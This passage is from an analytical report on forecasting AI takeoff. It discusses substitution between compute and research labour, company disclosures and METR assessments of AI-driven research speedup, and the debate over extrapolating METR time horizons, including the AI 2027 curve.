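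Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. Both figures are judgements that rest partly on his view, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible. The historical argument is a good reason to doubt that raw computing power and labour are strong complements, but we can't tell from it whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do.

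### Tasks that resist automation

A similar choice determines what happens when AI can do only some tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which AI improves technology and the extra output pays for more research and chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about this work, they calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI has automated 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. Their inputs are labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of tasks automated, all of which they describe as observable.

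The 13 per cent figure also depends on setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1. Davidson and colleagues say that this rules out bottlenecks from work only people can do. With an elasticity of 1, unlimited output on any fixed share of tasks, however small, makes total output unlimited.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity between tasks to 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that earn a share s of income, output would rise by a factor of

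(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Automating tasks that account for 13 per cent of income would give a one-off output gain of 6 per cent. Automating all cognitive work that could be done remotely, which they roughly put at a third of income, would give a gain of about 19 per cent (they round it to 18). At an elasticity of 0.5, automating all this remote work would raise output by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple output.

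Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks has better support than most inputs to takeoff models. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 per cent since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously, which is what an elasticity below 1 would predict. But all this evidence comes from the existing economy, and research may allow more substitution than manufacturing does.

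Bottlenecks slow growth in their model but don't necessarily stop it. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore more about how soon AI will automate the remaining tasks than about how much it has automated so far.

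Past data provide little evidence about whether some tasks will always need people. In their slower scenario, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people with one in which machines eventually do everything. The growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years and then diverge completely. The history of automation is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had done in each period. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their lower limit for how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

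### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and comparing how much they discover. Random allocation would remove the link between cheaper chips and larger models, which prevents a reliable estimate from historical data. Whitfill and Wu plan to run such trials.

The budgets have to differ a lot to estimate σ precisely, because doubling a team's staff gives almost the same result at σ = 0.83 as at 0.9. Cutting the team's computing power to a hundredth would leave 30 per cent of its research effort at σ = 2, 10 per cent at σ = 1, 6 per cent at 0.83 and 2 per cent at 0.5. Because the formula has constant returns, this cut is as informative about σ as giving the team a hundred times as many researchers, and it is far cheaper. Some teams would also need more of both inputs, to separate σ from the effect of researchers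 duplicating each other's work (λ). The manager survey suggested by Cunningham and colleagues asks about doubling both, for this reason or a similar one, but guesses about doublings could at best distinguish a σ near 0 from one near 1.

Only an AI company could run such a trial on frontier research. OpenAI spent about $1.7 billion on research compute and salaries in 2024, so a year-long trial with 5 per cent of that budget would have cost $85 million, though the teams would still have produced some research. Important discoveries are rare and teams copy each other's ideas, so a small trial might not give a clear answer. Universities could run a cheaper version in which people or AI agents try to make a small language model train faster. With agents, they could vary the amount of labour a thousandfold, but they would need to count the chips that run the agents separately from the chips used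 for experiments.

Another kind of experiment would test whether findings from small models hold for large ones. Josephson and colleagues added published improvements to a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at every scale cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. Josephson estimates from the literature that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and concludes that discoveries like this require a lot of computing power.

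The experiments don't establish that conclusion, because they used one small model and so couldn't measure how any gain changes with model size. They also left out better data and post-training. An improvement that helps large models most may also be visible in small ones. For example, the transformer's growing advantage was already clear in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny training runs, and a researcher could have extrapolated from them.

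In a better test, researchers would use only small training runs to choose the most promising of many new ideas, then try all of the ideas at full size. If the small runs correctly identified the best ideas, the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be much less plausible. Academic groups could run this test up to moderate sizes, but only a few companies can afford the full-size training runs. Those companies may already have much of the evidence in their records of ideas that worked on small models and failed on large ones.

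Even a well-run trial would measure σ only for the workers and the ratios of labour to compute it included. A few months might be too short for teams to reorganise around scarce chips, and the estimate would then be too low for the long run. Today's AI agents may also not be representative of systems that design better experiments than any person can. σ may also change as labour grows. A trial with a hundred times the usual labour per chip could yield an estimate of σ = 1, but research could still reach a limit at a hundred thousand times.

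## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it replaces researchers. To forecast this earlier stage, a modeller needs to know how much research productivity rises when AI systems become more capable by a given amount. Cunningham and colleagues use this as one of three inputs that determine whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself, and they consider it the hardest of the three to measure. The other two are the returns to research, r, and the gain in capability from better algorithms.

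### From lines of code to faster progress

AI companies mostly publish quantities that are easier to count than the speedup itself, such as the share of code that AI writes. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 16 writing code and 24 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI then writes more than 90 per cent of the code, and the researcher needs six hours to write the rest and check everything. The same work now takes 30 hours, so the researcher gets a third more done in a week.

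If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as Ben assumes, and σ is 1, research effort rises by just 10 per cent, because the researcher has no more chips for experiments than before. Capability also depends on training compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, software provides about 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Even if software progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, effective compute grows only about 4 per cent faster.

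| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Time saved on coding | 63% |
| Time saved on all the researcher's work | 25% |
| Share of tasks that need no human work | 0% |
| Rise in the researcher's output | 33% |
| Rise in research effort | 10% |
| Rise in the pace of overall progress | About 4% |

AI's share of the code can also rise because people use it to produce code they would otherwise have done without. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this as a reason for guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes over 800 fixes that its AI system, Claude, made in April 2026. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened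 otherwise, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding has a weight of one half in a researcher's work and σ is 1, eight times as much code means 2.8 times the output. The assumption that each line is as useful as before is the weak point, since Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

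### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the number of points an AI system gains when its effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). It comes from comparing existing models' scores with their training compute. This estimate assumes that better algorithms raise scores in the same way as more chips. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, which makes the threshold 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

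Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, which works out to about 15 per cent per point (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

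They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point.

Several of these numbers are uncertain. The staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points come from a different model. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give 4 per cent per point, and a fourfold gain in labour alone, with Ben's weight of one third, would give 3 per cent.

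On the other hand, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. Suppose productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

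The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on r. It is 31 per cent if r is 0.5 and 8 per cent if r is 2. Even if the 9 per cent estimate is right, it is below the threshold only if r is less than about 1.8. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is a useful guide to what companies should measure, but poor evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

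Cunningham and colleagues also suggest calculating the productivity gain from spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that one extra ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the rise in research effort per point. Even at 30 per cent, the share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. If the share were only a few per cent, either the staff estimates or the older studies must be badly wrong. There are no public data on the share.

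### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure that is closer to what takeoff modellers need. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

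If these percentages were the share of research tasks that AI can do, the share that only people can do would have fallen from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, a rate that would halve it in a year. The capability return has to exceed 1 for an explosion. With that rate, σ at 0.61 and research effort growing 2.4-fold a year, Tadepalli's formula would give a return of about 2, compared with Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 from time horizons.

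This calculation is rough because a company may let AI work alone on fewer or more tasks than AI can do, and because there are only two observations, five months apart. Anthropic's ratings for its 378 categories of research task would be more useful than the total, since they would show whether AI is taking over the tasks that delay the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures. By mid-August, its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. In the spring, they had run for less time than people worked. Agents still depend heavily on people, so this doesn't mean that the research workforce has quadrupled. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments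 per researcher was also at a record high, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too.

OpenAI's usage figures come closest to providing the missing spending share. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. The average must therefore be more than $940 a day, or $235,000 over a year of 250 working days. But an outsider can't convert this into a share of research spending without knowing how many researchers there are, what it costs OpenAI to supply a dollar's worth of AI, and how large the rest of the research budget is.

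### Staff estimates and controlled trials

Estimates of how much AI helps technical staff vary widely. Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 research employees in March 2026, and the company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found a median gain of 1.4- to 2-fold in the value of their work and a threefold gain in its speed. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6-fold.

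Some of the variation comes from whether the questions ask about speed or value, since a person who finishes low-value tasks three times as fast hasn't tripled the value of a week's work. METR also has doubts about the size of the estimates because its own staff gave the lowest of any group, perhaps knowing that people had misjudged their productivity in the past. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

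A controlled trial need not rely on people's impressions. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI and others without. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an online summary. The result gave good reason to distrust developers' own estimates, but it applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

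METR had trouble repeating the trial once developers had come to rely on AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound. The cut in pay from $150 an hour may also have changed who took part. METR also said that time measurements are unreliable for developers who run several agents at once (quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

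A trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI can miss the whole speedup if developers withhold some tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to eight. If the developer withholds those four tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial includes only the other six and shows no speedup. Developers will probably withhold more tasks as AI becomes more useful.

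Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. This could also reduce the problem above, because developers who won't work without AI might agree to take part. If each ECI point raised productivity by 15 per cent, teams whose model was five points ahead would be about twice as productive as the others. At 9 per cent per point, they would be about 1.5 times as productive. If all teams had the same chips for experiments, the trial would measure research output rather than just time saved, but that output would be hard to judge for the same reason as in the trials proposed for σ.

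### Working backwards from the pace of progress

An auditor can also check whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

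Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

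There is much less agreement about how far staff productivity must rise to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate of roughly ten times the observed gain, or about 40-fold. The post's own guess is about fivefold, and it interprets the AI Futures Model as implying about eightfold.

Most of this disagreement could come from different assumptions about how much research depends on computing power. At the growth rates in the example above, if growth in training compute doesn't speed up, software progress has to be 3.4 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If research depends only on labour, as Ann assumes, staff have to become 3.4 times as productive. If labour and computing power have equal weight, staff have to become 11 times as productive. With Ben's weight of two thirds on computing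 power, they have to become 38 times as productive, which is close to Anthropic's estimate.

METR's finding is therefore hard to reconcile with Ben's weight. The pace of progress had roughly doubled by October, but nobody had reported staff productivity gains anywhere near 38-fold. This is only weak evidence for Ann, though, because the acceleration may be closer to 1.4-fold than twofold, some of it had other causes, and AI may have helped staff far more in October than in March.

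### What reporting rules would reveal

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for most of the missing inputs. They want the training compute of recent models, research spending split between staff, experiments and running AIs as researchers, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces. They also want staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately, and a price index that companies would construct for their own research costs.

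Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest how to collect much of this. They think companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they have, how their computing power is distributed, and how their spending is divided between people and equipment, but that tracking how researchers spend their time would take more work. They want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Those totals would be enough to improve estimates of r, because the estimates already use average growth rates.

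By September 2026, Chan and colleagues were asking policymakers to consider making standardised reports to governments and outside auditors compulsory. They say existing rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. OpenAI also supports requiring companies to track their progress publicly. A common standard would be valuable in itself, because no one can compare Anthropic's share of lightly supervised work with OpenAI's agent-days.

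| Disclosure | Input it would inform | Would disclosure be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending by type, and staff numbers | Growth in research effort, needed for r | Yes, if companies buy a cost-effective mix |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, needed for r | Mostly, but gains that depend on scale need experiments |
| Spending on running AI researchers | Productivity gain per unit of capability | No, the value of a better model relative to more copies is also uncertain |
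| AI's share of work in each task category | Capability return in Tadepalli's model | Only with a value of σ from elsewhere |
| How researchers spend their time | Which human tasks hold up research | Partly, since companies can reorganise the work |
| Trials of newer models against older ones | Productivity gain per unit of capability | Yes, for today's models, but companies would have to run the trials |

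Companies have a commercial reason to keep these data private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

A company's public summary can also leave out useful detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

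Three inputs are unknown only because companies keep the data private: the recent growth of research effort, its division among human staff, experiments and AI researchers, and the training compute of recent models. Companies could also release their ratings of how far AI has taken over each kind of research task. With these figures, outsiders could calculate r much more precisely for the conditions of the past few years, but they would still have to estimate how much of past progress depended on larger training runs.

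Even the companies don't seem to know how much more capable AI increases productivity. METR saw the unredacted evidence and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Publishing that evidence would let more people analyse it, but a precise estimate will probably require trials that no company is known to have run.

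## Extrapolating capability trends to levels not yet reached

Takeoff models need estimates of how future AI systems will perform, and even a perfect trial of today's systems would not provide them. Modellers usually get these estimates by extending a trend, most often the growth of time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a version with 228 tasks. Software engineers typically made about four attempts in total at each task, and METR used the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. AI systems then attempted the same tasks,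 but METR didn't count how long they took.

METR's original method then fits a curve to each system's results:

log(p / (1−p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero. If a = 6 and b = 1, the 50% horizon is 2^6 = 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

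In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 21 months before the new report, which gives 4.2 months per doubling rather than 3.6, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

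Longer tasks are harder to measure, because METR has to pay someone for a working week to time a 40-hour task once, and the attempt may fail. In the comments on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistician who works with METR said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. The statistician also recalled that, for some tasks with both a timing and an expert's estimate, only 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

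The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR also needs tasks that the AI fails. If a system solves nearly every task, its results set a lower limit on its time horizon but barely constrain the upper limit. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

That noise can mislead even a specialist. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, up from a previous record of about five. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR's November figure of 27 hours, though it comes from different tasks, is close to her original forecast.

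The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If difficulty also rises little with length among tasks that take months, horizons could shoot up there without an unusual gain in ability, or they could stall if it rises steeply.

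### The slope, the shape and the finishing line

A forecast based on time horizons needs the current doubling time, the future shape of the curve, and the horizon at which an AI system could replace a researcher.

Data constrain the present doubling time of AI time horizons fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results to include uncertainty about the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, forecasts would be only a year too early at the current pace.

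ErnestScribbler couldn't test for a more serious bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, it has underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical engineer, and horizons are growing faster than they appear.

The slope can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but that the speedup might not extend to work that is hard to check. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its tasks in January 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is also about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

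The horizon at which the extrapolation should end is much less certain. For the *AI 2027* forecast described below, Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Moss also considers 125 years. The table shows how many months after November 2026 the 50% horizon would reach each length, starting from 27 hours and counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | First doubling 3.6 months, each 10% shorter than the last |
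|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 years | 67 | 34 | 23 |
| 125 years | 92 | 47 | 27 |

With steady doubling every 3.6 months, the choice of threshold changes the projected date by almost three years. Lifland and Jurkovic also required 80 per cent reliability, which would take longer to reach.

Choosing the time horizon at which to end an extrapolation is hard because an AI system with a long horizon on METR's tasks may not be a good researcher. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) notes that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks.

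If time horizons pass 1.5 months at the required reliability and companies still need their human programmers, Jurkovic's value for the horizon needed to replace them was too low. But we will learn the correct value only once AI replaces them, which is too late to forecast when that will happen.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting models extrapolated METR's 80% horizons to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The forecasters gave about 45% probability to each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the last.

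If the first doubling takes T0 and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, n doublings take

T0 × (1 − (1−α)^n) / α

This total never exceeds T0/α, however large n becomes, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. From a starting horizon H0, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

The model used H0 = 15 minutes, T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1. The exponent is then −6.58, and the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, which is January 2029 if counted from April 2025. The full model forecast earlier dates because it also assumed that AI would speed up research.

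In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. On the curve above, going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months takes ten doublings, or 29 months. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months takes 46 doublings, but only 45 months. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only about 16 months.

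titotal reports that a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the simulated runs used slower curves.

The example of a system with a horizon of nanoseconds shows that the curve's result depends almost entirely on T0 and α. It doesn't prove the curve wrong for real systems, because nobody would use the curve for a system like that. The modellers had fixed α at 10 per cent without giving a range or explaining the choice. At 5 per cent the horizon would become infinite in October 2032, and at 15 per cent in October 2027. A graph caption on the *AI 2027* website gave the figure as 15 per cent.

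titotal also objected that the data couldn't determine the shape. METR had 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted the faster-than-exponential curve to them, along with a rival that also grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. The two fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data. They reached Jurkovic's finishing line at dates from mid-2026 to never.

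### The case for the curve, and what changed

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data, and defends the curve with two arguments that don't depend on the data. One is that an AI system far more capable than people would beat them at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The other is that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and tracking a project. An AI system that can do a 1,000-year task has probably learned most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one, whereas one-minute and two-minute tasks have less in common.

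titotal doubts that long tasks will get easier in this way, because language models rely on training data and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. The argument from infinite horizons also depends on how one defines success. If an AI system has to succeed 80 per cent of the time and longer tasks always carry more risk of failure, its horizon stays finite even if it is better than any person. The AI Futures Project therefore measures success relative to what people can do.

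An infinite time horizon would still make sense. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. Likewise, a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

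The AI Futures Project is probably right that the curve would have to bend upwards before AI surpassed people at tasks of every length. But neither of its arguments shows when the bend would start or how sharp it would be, so they don't justify an α of 10 per cent from 2025 onwards.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo conceded several other points. They dropped an argument that companies now release models sooner after training, because it implied slower progress rather than faster. They also fixed a mistake in the code's calculation of AI's contribution to research, which moved the median date by nine months. After all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

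Lifland's revised model let α vary, but the AI Futures Project also said it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45 per cent probability. The exact shape of the growth curve matters less to the project's current forecasts, which rely mainly on coding uplift.

### What the trend since 2025 has settled

New measurements have ruled out some slow curves and some fast ones. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, they would have reached less than seven hours by November 2026, a quarter of METR's figure for that month. titotal calculated that the *AI 2027* curve, using Jurkovic's inputs and including AI's help with research, would reach an 80% horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026. METR's November figure is about a tenth of that, even at the easier standard of 50% reliability.

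Some people rejected the curve too early. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter thought this was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, because the graph on its website reached four hours by the end of 2025. But according to titotal, Lifland had confirmed that the graph didn't come from the model. When the model leaves out AI's help with research, its curve gives 28 minutes for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Steady doubling every 4.5 months gives the same figure.

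The curve without AI's help with research is still plausible. It implies 5.2 doublings between April 2025 and November 2026, while steady doubling every 3.6 months implies 5.3. If both are extended from November 2026, they differ by a factor of two only around June 2027. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so its data may not separate the curves until later, perhaps January 2028, when they would differ tenfold. That would be four months after the *AI 2027* curve passes Jurkovic's finishing line, too late to test that forecast, and only four months before it reaches Lifland's in May 2028.

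More sophisticated statistics haven't removed the problem. Moss fitted four growth shapes to the data METR had by early 2026, and all four fitted about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a 125-year horizon was July 2032 with steady exponential growth and December 2029 with one of the accelerating shapes. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at an unknown date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

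### Training requirements and the FLOP gap

Every training run that falls short of full automation sets a lower limit on the training requirement in Davidson's model and GATE. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, by Epoch AI's figure, to nearly 10^28 effective FLOP by the end of 2026. Reaching 10^33, the bottom of GATE's range for the requirement, would take another four and a half years. No run so far has therefore ruled out any of that range.

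Evidence from current systems can still indicate that the requirement is too high. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI did 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with little supervision, which is above the 20 per cent of cognitive tasks at which Davidson's takeoff starts. Research at one company isn't the whole economy, but if that month roughly marks the start of takeoff, Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude puts the requirement between 10^31 and 10^32, below the bottom of GATE's range.

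Davidson's own views have moved in the same direction. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that AI is much better at AI research than he had realised and that full automation is closer. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. The AI Futures Project says his 2023 model was far off on some key inputs, and that correcting them moves the model's median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

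The calculated requirement depends on the effective FLOP gap, which nobody can measure until full automation, though waiting does narrow the range. If takeoff began in August 2026, another year without full automation would rule out gaps of less than about one order of magnitude, and another two years would rule out gaps of less than about two. Small gaps imply the fastest takeoffs, so ruling them out would be useful to a government. But if the true gap is small, there will be no clear evidence of its size until takeoff has finished.

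### Research taste beyond the human range

In the AI Futures Model, a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. To forecast what happens after full automation, the modeller also needs a value for taste that is far better than any person's.

Suppose, for illustration, that the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median and four times as productive. If each standard deviation multiplies productivity by the same factor, an AI system ten standard deviations above the median would be about 100 times as productive as the median researcher. If each standard deviation adds the same amount, the AI system would be 11 times as productive. If people already choose experiments almost as well as possible, the AI system might be only five times as productive.

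The first two assumptions differ even within the human range. At 1.5 standard deviations, one implies that a researcher is twice as productive as the median, and the other two and a half times as productive. A company could try to measure this before takeoff by giving researchers the same computing budget and comparing their results, but that wouldn't show whether the pattern holds at ten standard deviations. Models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR suggests that, for this kind of judgement at least, they are still well within the human range. Direct evidence about superhuman taste will come only from systems that have it, and by then companies will probably be using those systems to direct research.

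### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Ann's forecast also reaches infinity in a finite time, because her doubling time falls from 4.5 months to zero in about 17 months. Ord argues that this result depends on treating progress as continuous. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, such as when one system helps design and train its successor, which then does the same. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

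Ord proves that growth in such a process becomes infinite in finite time only if the total duration of all the rounds is finite and the gains add up without limit. If every round takes at least three months, at most five can finish within Ann's 17 months. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite, however large the individual gains are.

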